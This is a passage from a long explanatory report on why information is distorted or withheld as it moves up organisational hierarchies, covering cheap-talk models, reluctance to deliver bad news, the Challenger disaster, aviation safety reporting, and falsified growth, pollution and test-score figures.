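A manager chooses what to pass on, and the director interprets it knowing what the manager wants. The 0.8⁵ calculation leaves this out and treats the manager rather like a bad telephone line. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies a chain in which every member may try to influence the final decision and no message can be verified.

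The earlier example illustrates their results. An engineer wants the director to build 0.05 more of the pipeline than the ground justifies. He can credibly say only "poor", "fair" or "good", and she then builds 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 of it. Now suppose he has to report through a district manager, who wants her to build m more than the ground justifies. When the manager hears "poor", he would like her to build 0.07 + m. He passes the word on truthfully if that amount is closer to 0.07 than to 0.30, that is, if m is below about 0.117. The manager can therefore have more than twice the engineer's bias without doing any damage.

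A manager with a bias of 0.15 would change "poor" to "fair". The director would expect this, so the arrangement with three words would no longer work. The engineer could still use two words, one for ground that justifies less than 0.4 of the pipeline and one for anything better. The manager would pass both on faithfully if his bias was no more than 0.25, but with a larger bias, no information would reach the director.

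These are *pure-strategy equilibria*, stable arrangements in which nobody chooses at random. Ambrus and colleagues show that in these equilibria the order of the intermediaries makes no difference, and no intermediary can improve on direct communication. In the example, a manager passes the words on if his bias is small enough, wherever he sits in the chain. Ten managers with a bias of 0.1 therefore do no more harm than one. Similarly, in a related model, *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, one of the sender's best strategies is to aim at persuading whoever in the chain is hardest to persuade.

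Losses caused only by conflicting aims therefore need not compound, so Williamson's multiplication does not describe them. But the managers in these models never mishear, never run out of time, and know each other's aims exactly. A real chain of managers will also make the kind of errors Bartlett described.

An intermediary can help if he sometimes chooses at random what to pass on. Suppose the engineer wants to build 0.30 more of the pipeline than the ground justifies, a bias so large that the director can't believe anything he tells her directly. He reports instead to a cautious manager, who wants to build 0.10 less than the ground justifies. The engineer says "poor" if the ground justifies building less than 0.2 of the pipeline, and "good" otherwise. The manager always passes on "poor", but he changes "good" to "poor" at random, three times in eight. The director builds 0.4 of the pipeline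 when she hears "poor" and 0.6 when she hears "good".

Nobody gains by departing from this arrangement. When the manager hears "good", he expects the ground to justify 0.6 and would like the director to build 0.5, so he has no preference between the two words. An engineer whose ground justifies only 0.1 wants 0.4, and he gets it by truthfully reporting "poor", because the director knows that the word now covers many better sites too. Although the manager misreports much of what he hears, his involvement modestly reduces the director's average squared error, from 0.083 to 0.073.

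The numbers follow from formulas in the *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011). The appendix also explains why no manager has to choose at random. If the others are slightly unsure how cautious a manager is, more cautious managers will downgrade a good report and less cautious ones will pass it on, so the choice looks random to everyone else.

An intermediary can help even when he is biased in the same direction as the expert. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction* finds this in a version of the model with a limited number of possible states, though only if the expert could already convey some information directly. Mediation more generally has some experimental support. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) found that players separated good cases from bad ones more often with mediation, and earned moderately more. But senders using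 a mediator revealed less than the theory predicted.

Two managers reporting in parallel can get information to the director that would be distorted if it passed through a single line. In another example from the appendix, the engineer's bias is 0.1 and each of two managers has a bias of 0.8. Either manager alone would turn every bad report into a good one. But if the engineer tells both of them and each reports to the director, she can respond to any disagreement by building nothing. Neither manager wants that, so both pass on what they heard. This works only if both heard exactly the same thing and did not agree on a story beforehand.

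### What layers are good for

A manager in the middle can make honesty easier by combining reports. Migrow's *Designing Communication Hierarchies* (2018) gives an example in which two experts both want a decision-maker to build more than she should, by an amount b. Each expert sees one piece of evidence, good or bad, and good evidence is more likely when she should build more. If both report to her directly, both will tell the truth only when b is at most 1/8. If instead one tells the other, who then reports either that both pieces were bad or that at least one was good, she builds 1/4 in the first case and 5/8 in the second. The only lie available after two bad pieces would raise the amount by 3/8, so both experts prefer honesty as long as b is at most 3/16. When b is between 1/8 and 3/16, the decision-maker is better off with the vague report because she could not have trusted precise ones.

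Summaries can also keep managers from simply repeating what they are told. Suppose three surveys of a site are each right 70% of the time, and a manager's own inspection is right 80% of the time. If he knows that all three surveys found the ground safe, the odds in favour of safety are about 13 to 1. His own inspection can shift those odds only by a factor of 4, so he reports "safe" even if he found the ground unsafe. But if he knows only that most of the surveys found it safe, the odds are 3.6 to 1, and his report depends on his own inspection.

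Withholding the details still makes a single manager less accurate. He will be right about 85% of the time if he sees all three surveys, compared with 80% if he sees only the summary. The summary does better when many people inspect the site. If seven managers reach their verdicts without seeing one another's, and the director follows the majority, she will be right 97% of the time when they get the summary and 95% when they get the full details. The full details do worse because whenever the surveys agree, all seven managers repeat them, whatever they find on site.

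A different argument for the chain of command is that it can help a firm hire better workers. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2001) models a firm with a head, a manager and a worker whom the manager recruits. If the worker turns out to be better than the manager and can prove it to the head, she gets his job. A weak manager therefore has a reason to hire someone even weaker, but a poor worker also lowers the results by which the head judges him. If the firm stops workers from talking to the head, a good worker is less of a threat and the manager is more willing to hire her.

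Forbidding workers to go over their managers' heads leaves in place some bad managers whom a better worker could have exposed. Friebel and Raith found that, depending on the numbers in their model, a firm may do best to forbid such communication entirely, allow some of it, or allow all of it. A ban is more useful where the head cannot easily monitor hiring, where good recruits are hard to find, and where pay comes late in a career that employees cannot easily continue elsewhere. The firm could also promote by seniority, move promoted workers to other units, or guarantee managers their jobs, as universities do, but these alternatives also have drawbacks.

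As evidence, Friebel and Raith cite a survey in which only 9% of 305 firms let subordinates appraise their managers, and management writers who warn of retaliation. This evidence fits their theory, but it would also fit a simpler one, in which managers resist appraisal to protect themselves and the firm gains nothing. Their argument is also about information on who is good at his job, while the engineer wants to report that the ground is moving. These two kinds of information are hard to separate if the engineer's message is that his manager ignored the first warning.

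### A test inside one company

Economists and psychologists disagree about whether adding levels to a hierarchy makes a middle manager pass more or less information upward. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1986 that he will pass on more, because superiors who check his choices can catch his mistakes. Many psychologists expect him to pass on less, because he fears criticism or feels he has no control over the outcome. Reitzig and Maciejovsky tested both views in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (2015).

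Reitzig and Maciejovsky studied a consumer goods company that in 2006 invited all of its roughly 50,000 employees to submit ideas online. A middle manager read each idea and decided whether it might be useful beyond his region. If so, he passed it to his superiors. If he thought it useful only locally, he and his peers decided what to do with it. They analysed 9,765 ideas that 110 middle managers had assessed, controlling for features such as the length of each proposal, the manager's age and the size of his business unit.

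Managers in more hierarchical units passed fewer ideas up. Each additional manager at a unit's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas from below. Hierarchy had no visible effect on which ideas managers judged locally useful, which suggests that managers in more hierarchical units were not just harder to please. But hierarchy was measured by unit, and the managers came from only three business units, so some other difference between the units could have produced the result. Reitzig and Maciejovsky examined several other explanations, including differences in rewards between units, and rejected them.

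They then ran an experiment in which 60 students played middle managers with one or two simulated superiors. In each round a student saw ten ideas, five of them good, and had enough money to investigate six fully. In the basic version, adding a second superior did not significantly change the number of ideas students passed on, though it rose slightly, as Sah and Stiglitz would predict. Some students then faced a fine for passing on a bad idea. With the fine, a second superior reduced the number passed on by about a tenth of an idea per round, and the evidence for an effect was weak. Others paid a fee for every idea they passed on, good or bad, to represent the trouble of answering questions about it. With the fee, a second superior reduced the number by about two.

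The fee was meant to measure a lack of control, but it measures paperwork at least as much. Reitzig and Maciejovsky also set the fines and fees so that students who had to pay them would earn more by passing on fewer ideas when they had two superiors. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to such deterrents, but not how strong those deterrents are in a real company. If they are strong, the estimate of 0.8⁵ is too optimistic, because adding a level also lowers the chance that each manager below it will pass something on. The employees in the field study could win gifts and recognition for suggesting better products and processes, whereas an engineer reporting that the ground is moving can expect neither.

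## Why bad news is withheld

The engineer at the pumping station could also leave the moving ground out of his report. He would fill his ten pages with pipe deliveries and staffing, and every sentence would be true. Even without a reward for good news, he has enough reason to do this if speaking up has some downside for him and he doubts it will help.

Suppose an engineer knows that warning about a building's foundation would mean an unpleasant week of meetings, and he would put up with twenty such weeks to see the foundation repaired. He will then speak up only if he thinks the warning has more than a one-in-twenty chance of success. If he has already sent three warnings and heard nothing back, he may reasonably put the chance lower than that and stay silent, even if he is neither ambitious nor afraid.

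The director will find it hard to punish an engineer who withheld a warning. Suppose 100 stations are on moving ground, and engineers notice the movement at 60 but report it at only 30. She eventually discovers the 70 stations where the ground was moving and no one warned her. The engineers at 30 of them knew, and those at the other 40 had noticed nothing. If she punishes all 70, most of them will have hidden nothing, and everyone else will start reporting hairline cracks to be safe. To punish only those who knew, she has to prove what each engineer knew two years ago.

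An engineer can hide a bad survey if some engineers have no survey, because the director can't tell him from one who never looked. If she knew that every engineer had a survey he could withhold but not fake, hiding a bad one would in theory fail. The engineer with the best ground would show his survey. The director would then know that the others had worse ground, so the engineer with the next best survey would show his too, and so on until she could take silence to mean the worst. Economists call this *unravelling*. A monthly form with a question about whether the ground has moved makes hiding movement harder, since an engineer would have to leave a conspicuous blank or lie.

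### The MUM effect

People hold back bad news even when they have no career at stake. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the *MUM effect*, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes Rosen and Tesser's 1970 experiment. While each of 36 people worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant should call home, for good news in some cases and bad news in others. That participant, who was really an actor, then walked in. All but one person told him there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him so, but when it was bad, only 26% did, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

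Two years later Tesser, Rosen and a colleague ran a version with two actors, only one of whom was expecting news. When the other actor returned first, 85% of participants told him about the call and whether the news was good or bad. When the actor expecting news returned, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad. Weenig, Groenenboom and Wilke (2001), in *Bad News Transmission as a Function of the Definitiveness of Consequences*, likewise cite research on rumours suggesting that people are sometimes less reluctant to spread bad news. A whole field office may therefore discuss the moving ground while nobody tells the director.

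The effect also appears outside the laboratory. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if lost. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, cites a study in which staff at an agency for disabled people took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an award.

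These differences could also arise because people are eager to share good news. Dibble tested this by having 114 people give a stranger a high, medium or low test score. The lower the score, the longer people delayed and the more reluctant they were to give it. Eagerness to share good news cannot explain the difference between the medium and low scores.

### Fear of blame and fear of causing distress

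Psychologists disagree about whether people who hold back bad news are protecting themselves or the recipient. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had people give test results to someone who, they were told, either could or could not see them through a two-way mirror. According to *The MUM Effect*, a summary by the consultancy The Decision Lab, people who thought they were visible were much slower to deliver bad results than good ones, while those who thought they were hidden showed no such delay. This suggests that messengers are concerned about how they appear. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) also favours this explanation, because in its experiment with 165 pairs of women the delay was much the same whether the recipient was a close friend or a stranger.

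Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, came to a different conclusion. He asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, the 309 students whose answers he used rated their reluctance at 5.44 on average if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame (standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12). Fear of making a bad impression did not predict it.

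We might expect the two methods to disagree, because people who want to seem caring will want to seem caring on a questionnaire too. A delay measured in seconds is therefore better evidence of their motives. But Dibble also explains that blame mattered little in his scenario because the messenger had not caused the friend to fail the exam. An engineer who reports a problem with his own foundation can be blamed for it.

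A subordinate's fear of being blamed for bad news would be realistic. The British Psychological Society reports that Leslie John and colleagues at Harvard ran 11 experiments on how people see those who bring them news. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2. Participants disliked assistants who brought bad news, although the assistants had no control over it. Rulers and managers who punish messengers add a penalty to the dislike that messengers already face.

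Whether people pass on bad news may also depend on how much they rely on the recipient. *A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* reports a study in which 275 students read scenarios that varied the news and how much they depended on the recipient. The students were more likely to say they would pass on good news than bad, and the size of the gap varied with their dependence. However, they were only imagining what they would do.

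None of these experiments reproduces the engineer's position. Their messengers usually had no duty to speak, would probably not meet the recipient again, and had little at stake in the news themselves. Head and colleagues made the duty explicit by telling 35 students, who played middle managers, to pass every budget decision to the supervisors below them. The students delivered refusals face to face more often than by memo or telephone, the opposite of what Head and colleagues had expected from the MUM effect. Clear orders to pass on a message may therefore reduce reluctance, though these students were sending bad news down the hierarchy to people who could not punish them.

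### Trust, ambition and the sense that it is useless

In three laboratory experiments reported in *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974), Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts varied whether a message went up, down or sideways, how much the sender trusted the receiver, and how much influence the receiver had. People sending messages upward tended to screen out unfavourable material, and they held back more from a receiver they distrusted.

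Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed over 300 clerical and managerial staff across eight ranks of a public utility. The Decision Lab reports that staff who trusted their supervisor and found him supportive distorted information less, and were especially less likely to withhold part of what they had heard. Staff who were unsure what their job required distorted information more. Some people may therefore stay silent because they don't know that they are supposed to report a problem.

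In *Can we talk?*, Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021) surveyed employees of a large health-care organisation over three weeks about the "hierarchical MUM effect", which means deliberately withholding information from a supervisor or reporting it in a way that hides the unpleasant details. Employees with a good relationship with their supervisor felt more empowered and withheld less. The link was stronger where people were less fixated on the bottom line.

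Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study of silence at work, and 85% recalled at least one important problem that they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Their reasons included fear of being seen as troublemakers, fear of damaging a relationship, and the belief that speaking up would change nothing. A reputation as a troublemaker can prevent a promotion, so ambitious employees may stay silent even in a firm that never punishes anyone openly.

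All of this evidence is limited because people who conceal things from their boss may also conceal them from a researcher. Employees also rate their supervisor and their own candour in the same survey, so someone who dislikes his boss may exaggerate both the boss's faults and his own silence. The causation could also be reversed, since a supervisor may become less supportive after discovering that a subordinate hid something. The surveys are better at identifying the reasons people recognise in themselves for withholding information than at measuring how much they withhold.

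Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers about their status reports for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007). The managers deliberately biased 60% of their reports, making about 40% of all reports too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. Using a mathematical model, the researchers estimated that only 10 to 15% of the biased reports were accurate, and only because deliberate pessimism happened to cancel out a manager's honest mistake about how the project was going. These figures rely on what managers admitted about themselves, since nobody compared the reports with the projects.

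### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the low ones from management. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

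The main engines worked properly on Challenger's last flight, but Feynman investigated them to see whether the same gap existed elsewhere.

| Who made the estimate | Risk of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre in charge of the engines | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
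| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rank does not explain all of this, because the manufacturer's engineers were 33 times as optimistic as those at Marshall. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, though only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. Feynman roughly estimated that if one more surprise occurred in the next 250,000 seconds, the risk would be 1 in 500 for each engine on each mission, not counting faults that NASA already knew about and had not fixed.

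Feynman (1987) later described asking three engineers and a middle manager at Marshall to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The manager, Mr Lovingood, had just assured him that engineers and management agreed about the engines. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200, while Lovingood wrote that the risk could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 per cent confident, and finally put the risk at 1 in 100,000. Four people are a tiny sample, but the engineers' astonishment suggests that they had never compared figures with him.

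In Feynman's account, the man who gave the figure of 1 in 100,000 was sitting in the same room as the engineers, and their estimate had apparently not reached him at all. The account therefore does not support The Decision Lab's explanation, which attributes the figure to the head of NASA and holds that each level probably made the estimate more optimistic on its way up to him.

The Shuttle's flight record had not yet shown the management figure to be wrong either. Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight. Even if each flight had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%, so a manager could sincerely believe the risk was a thousand times smaller. Feynman thought managers might have been sincere, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" between them and the engineers. His other explanation was that managers wanted to assure the government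 of success so that it would keep paying.

Unlike the engine estimates, news of the faulty seals had been sent up the hierarchy. Engineers had written letters with phrases such as "HELP!" and "This is a RED ALERT!", yet senior managers told the commission that they had known nothing about the problem. Feynman learned of it in one day of briefings at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, before he flew to Washington. One reason the news moved slowly was that NASA discussed the seals only at the reviews that decided whether to fly, along with many other matters, and not between flights.

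Officials also came to treat warning signs as evidence of safety when flights survived them. Gas had burned a third of the way through the radius of an O-ring on an earlier flight, and a test had found that a ring failed only when cut through a full radius. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to burn at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. An official who believed in the safety factor could leave the damage out of a summary without thinking that he was hiding anything.

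On the night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, told Marshall not to fly below 53°F. The temperature at launch was 29°F. People at Marshall called the recommendation appalling and asked Thiokol to reconsider. One Thiokol manager changed his mind after someone at Marshall told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his engineering one. According to Feynman, the engineers never changed theirs. Those at the top did not get the engineers' recommendation that night because a manager had already overruled it, and more courage among the engineers would not have got it to them.

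Some people at the bottom had information but no usable way to report it. Workers who assembled the boosters at the Kennedy Space Center had noticed many problems and had ideas for fixing them, but they had to report in writing, and many could not write a good memo. Their superior, Mr Lamberth, told Feynman that he had admonished them for ignoring the manual while forcing a rocket back into a round shape. In fact they had followed the manual exactly, but it was wrong, and their foreman had never heard of any admonishment.

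The commission had a similar problem. Feynman gave his findings on the engines to its executive officer, who promised to show them to everybody. Feynman later discovered that the other commissioners had not seen them. The officer said he had meant the staff, but the staff members Feynman asked had not seen them either.

Feynman's theory was that the goal of reaching the moon had united NASA's managers and engineers, but that afterwards NASA had to persuade Congress to fund the Shuttle, and exaggerated how cheap it would be and how often it would fly. Managers then preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties, because they could make their claims more honestly if they didn't know. He admitted that many people had told him the theory was wrong. It fits the case of the seals better than the theory that engineers were too timid to speak up. But NASA handled the Shuttle's flight software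 well. A separate group tested each new version as a hostile customer would, everyone treated a late error as serious, and Feynman found that managers and engineers communicated well. Pressure from Congress fell on the whole Shuttle programme, so it can't be the only thing that determined whether managers listened.

### When silence spreads

People also learn from their colleagues whether to report bad news. *When bad news is sugarcoated* (Fang, Kim and Milliken, 2014) models an organisation whose members sometimes misreport performance, especially when it falls short of the target. How readily they do so depends partly on what others do. In the model, organisations with a lot of distortion tended to perform worse, but a low rate of sugarcoating was, in some conditions, less harmful than earlier writing suggested.

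A simple calculation, made for this report, shows why social influence matters. Suppose two field offices have equally honest engineers, who would each conceal a bad month 10% of the time if all their colleagues reported honestly. In both offices, engineers conceal more often as the share of colleagues who conceal rises. If an engineer's rate rises by 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in that share, concealment in the office settles at about 17%. If it rises by 8 points, concealment settles at 50%.

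A little concealment could be harmless if it hid only bad luck. Firms tend to look for new methods when results fall below target, but a field office that misses its target because of a rainy month doesn't need to change how it works. Hiding the shortfall would then save the firm a pointless reorganisation. This argument fails for a lasting problem such as moving ground, which will still be there next month.

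### What gets people to report

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight nursing units in two hospitals to learn whether better teams make fewer mistakes with drugs. She at first seemed to find the opposite, because units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected errors. She suspected that their nurses were more willing to talk about errors, so she sent in a research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor her hypothesis. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

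The explanation is plausible, though eight units is a small sample and no one knew how many errors each had really made. If one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 20%, the first records 16 errors and the second records 6. A hospital director who reads the counts as measures of safety will praise the second unit and investigate the first. So a rise in reported errors after a new manager arrives may be good news, unless a measure that doesn't depend on the staff's candour, such as patients' blood tests, shows otherwise.

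American aviation designed its reporting system to reduce pilots' fear of blame. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash some weeks earlier and had told their company, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked this way ever since.

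A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees or makes a mistake can report it to NASA. Analysts may telephone for details, then remove the name and anything else that could identify the person before the report enters a public database. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation another way, it still records it but waives the fine or suspension, provided that the person reported it to NASA within ten days, did not act deliberately, and has not committed another violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes get no protection. The engineer at the pumping station would need a similar arrangement at his company, with someone outside his chain of managers to write to and a promise that he will not lose his job over an honest mistake he reports. Whistleblowers also go outside the chain, but usually to accuse someone else, and they are not promised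 leniency in return.

The system is much better at revealing that a hazard exists than at measuring how common it is. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports on a problem is at best a minimum for how often it happens. If reports of near misses on runways double in a year, there may have been more near misses, more flights, or a union newsletter that reminded pilots about immunity. Immunity also skews which mistakes get reported. Pilots have a strong reason to file within ten days if they know a controller saw on radar that they had strayed from their assigned altitude, but no reason except conscience to report a mistake that nobody else could have noticed.

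## When reported numbers decide careers

The director of the waterworks company can't read everything that 625 field offices write, but she can compare districts on a single figure and promote the managers who do well on it.

Suppose she notices that customer complaints closely follow the number of leaks. A district with 20 leaks gets about 200 complaints a month, and one with 10 leaks gets about 100. She announces that she will promote only district managers with fewer than 100 complaints. A manager can meet this target by mending pipes. He can also open the telephone line for only two hours a day or, since his own staff keep the count, leave out half the calls. A year later, districts with 8 leaks and districts with 20 all report about 90 complaints, so the count no longer helps her find the failing pipes. It was a good guide before partly because nobody had a reason to change it.

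This is an example of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The later, blunter version people usually cite, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, overstates the point. Some managers will still mend their pipes, and the director may prefer fewer leaks and an unreliable count to an accurate count and no repairs.

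She could send someone to check the counts. But Wallace (2014) points out in *Juking the Stats?* that in dictatorships, monitors who work under a local official may know the truth but be unwilling to report it, while outside monitors are willing but struggle to find it out. Researchers who doubt an official figure face the same difficulty as outside monitors, so they usually compare the figure with another that is harder to fake, or look for patterns that honest figures would not produce.

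### Growth and electricity in Chinese provinces

China's Communist Party considers economic growth when it decides which provincial leaders to promote, although connections and tax revenue may count for more at the highest levels. The statisticians who calculate each province's GDP growth work under those same leaders.

According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, called GDP figures "man-made". To judge the economy of Liaoning province, he looked instead at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. He trusted the freight figures because the railway charges by weight, and the lending figures because banks charge interest. An official who overstated freight would also have to account for the missing fees.

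Wallace tested the GDP figures against the first of Li's measures, electricity consumption. Few people pay attention to the electricity figures, so leaders have less reason to alter them. For 30 provinces in each year from 2000 to 2009, he subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth. He then compared years in which a province changed its party secretary or governor with other years. Leaders always have a reason to exaggerate, but they have the most to gain when promotions are being decided.

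In years with a change of leader, reported GDP growth was about 1 percentage point higher relative to electricity growth. The evidence is moderate, since three of the four annual estimates are significant only at the 10% level. In quarterly data the gap was 1.2 to 1.5 points. Wallace notes that an extra 1.5 points could turn a middling growth rate of 10% into one of the best in the country.

The gap could be real if departing leaders spent heavily on things that need little electricity. Wallace controlled for the size of the service sector and the growth of construction, and the gap remained. Honest figures could also show a similar pattern if the party tends to promote people after a good year in industries that use little power, and his controls only partly rule this out. He also can't tell whether the outgoing or the incoming leader inflated the figure.

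Senior officials seem to know about the exaggeration, and the pattern does not prove that anyone in Beijing was fooled. Wallace suggests that a local leader who reports high growth may be showing that he understands how the political system works. A false figure of this kind conveys loyalty, but the centre still lacks a reliable growth rate.

The national figures have a similar gap. After the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, China's electricity production fell, and by early 2009 it was 10% lower than a year before. Reported GDP growth slowed only to 6.8%. This is weak evidence because it is a single episode, and heavy industry, which uses a lot of electricity, may have shrunk faster than the rest of the economy. But the gap opened when the government most needed good news.

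### Night lights and dictators' growth figures

Electricity figures also come from officials, who sometimes have their own reasons to alter them. Wallace mentions that China's electricity series jumped in 2002, after a correction for coal use that had gone unreported while the government was closing small mines. Satellites avoid this problem. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) presents a method for using the brightness of lights at night to improve growth estimates for countries with poor national accounts.

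Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP growth with growth in night lights to test whether governments report honestly. He found that the same increase in brightness goes with more reported growth in dictatorships than in democracies, and the extra growth may be exaggeration. He estimates that dictatorships overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A dictatorship whose economy really grows by 4% a year would then report 5.4%, and after ten years its reported growth would total 69% instead of 48%.

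The same brightness might go with more output in a dictatorship even if the figures are honest, for instance if its economy relied on different industries or fewer of its people had electricity. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, Martinez (2018) tested whether differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation or electrification explained the gap, and none did. The gap was also larger in years of low growth and before elections, when a government has more reason to exaggerate. A stable difference between economies would not produce that timing.

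Martinez also looked at the separate components of GDP. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, he says that autocracies don't inflate their trade figures, which other countries can check against their own. They mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which no outsider verifies. This pattern fits deliberate falsification well. The gap might also arise because dictatorships spend more on armies and dams that add little light, but that would not easily explain why it changes before elections.

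These results don't show who is deceiving whom. A ruler may order his statisticians to add a point to the national figure, misleading only the public. Provincial officials could produce the same figure by inflating their own numbers, in which case the ruler may believe it too. Wallace's evidence on changes of provincial leader is therefore more relevant to officials misleading their superiors, even though his estimates are less precise.

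### Too many days just below the limit

A target with a sharp threshold can reveal false reporting even without a second measure. In the 2000s, the Chinese government graded cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", on which an index of air pollution stayed at or below 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, describe the rule for 2006 to 2010. A city got 20 points if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. In between, its score was

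20 × (p − 30%) / 55%,

where p was the share of blue-sky days. One more such day a year was therefore worth about 0.1 points. A city gained this by lowering the index from 101 to 99, but it gained nothing by lowering it from 180 to 120, although that would have been far better for people's lungs.

Weather affects pollution too much for a city to control it exactly, so the number of days at each level should change smoothly around the limit. Suppose an honest city has 40 days a year just below the limit and 38 just above it. If officials lower the reported figure to just below the limit on 15 of those 38 days, the city will report 55 days just below and 23 just above. Ghanem and Zhang looked for such a sudden drop in ten years of daily data from 113 cities. They used confidential measurements of each pollutant instead of the published index, because the number of days at each index value can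 jump at 100 even when everyone reports honestly. For sulphur dioxide, one point of the index covers about three times as wide a range of concentrations above 100 as below it.

For PM10, the small particles that caused most of the bad days, they found a suspicious drop in 61 cities, or 55%. Chance alone would produce about six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. When they repeated the test at arbitrary levels where officials had nothing to gain, the drops almost entirely disappeared.

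Cities also closed factories temporarily to reach their targets. Closures would put more days below the limit, but they should not cause a sharp break at the limit itself, because pollution also depends on the wind, which cities can't control. Ghanem and Zhang still call their evidence only suggestive. Their test would also miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because that shifts the whole distribution without creating a break.

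To find out when officials were most likely to falsify reports, the researchers compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar weather and visibility. Weather stations record visibility, and their staff have no stake in a city's pollution grade. In nine pairs, the two cities' reports differed suspiciously, mostly on days with clear air and little wind. Residents can see that a claim of clean air is false when there is smog, but they can't see the difference between pollution readings of 98 and 104. The comparison assumes that neighbouring cities have equally clean air in the same weather, which may not be true if, for example, one is closer to the sea.

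Officials could lower a city's reported pollution without inventing a reading. A daily average for PM10 needed only 12 hours of valid measurements, so a city could blame faulty equipment and discard the worst hours. If the level was 90 for half the day and 130 for the other half, discarding the worse half lowered the average from 110 to 90.

By 2015 China's environment ministry said that some local officials had tampered with air-quality figures or made them up, and it planned a two-year investigation, according to Dialogue Earth (2015). In October 2016, the authorities arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that in December the country's top court and prosecutor's office made such tampering a criminal matter. It also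 describes a new trade of pollution consultants who specialise in falsifying emissions data. Greenstone, He and colleagues found that automatic monitors changed the reported pollution levels even though satellites detected no change in the air.

### Cheating on school tests in Chicago

Some teachers in democracies falsify figures too, though they face no prison sentence for poor results. From 1996, Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation and threatened to replace their staff. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. Teachers handled the answer sheets used for both decisions.

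In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) used every answer given by every pupil in grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes whose scores rose sharply one year and fell or barely rose the next, as would happen if a teacher had changed the answers and the children had learned nothing. They also looked for odd answer patterns, such as identical blocks of answers on many sheets, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

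Honest classes can show either sign, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many showed both. Suppose that if 1,000 classes were all honest, 10% would have a sharp rise and fall in scores and 10% would have odd answers, with no connection between the two. About 10 classes would then have both by chance. If 50 actually have both, at least 40 probably cheated. Jacob and Levitt refined this calculation to allow for some connection between the two signs in honest classes. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classes each year, or about 200 classes.

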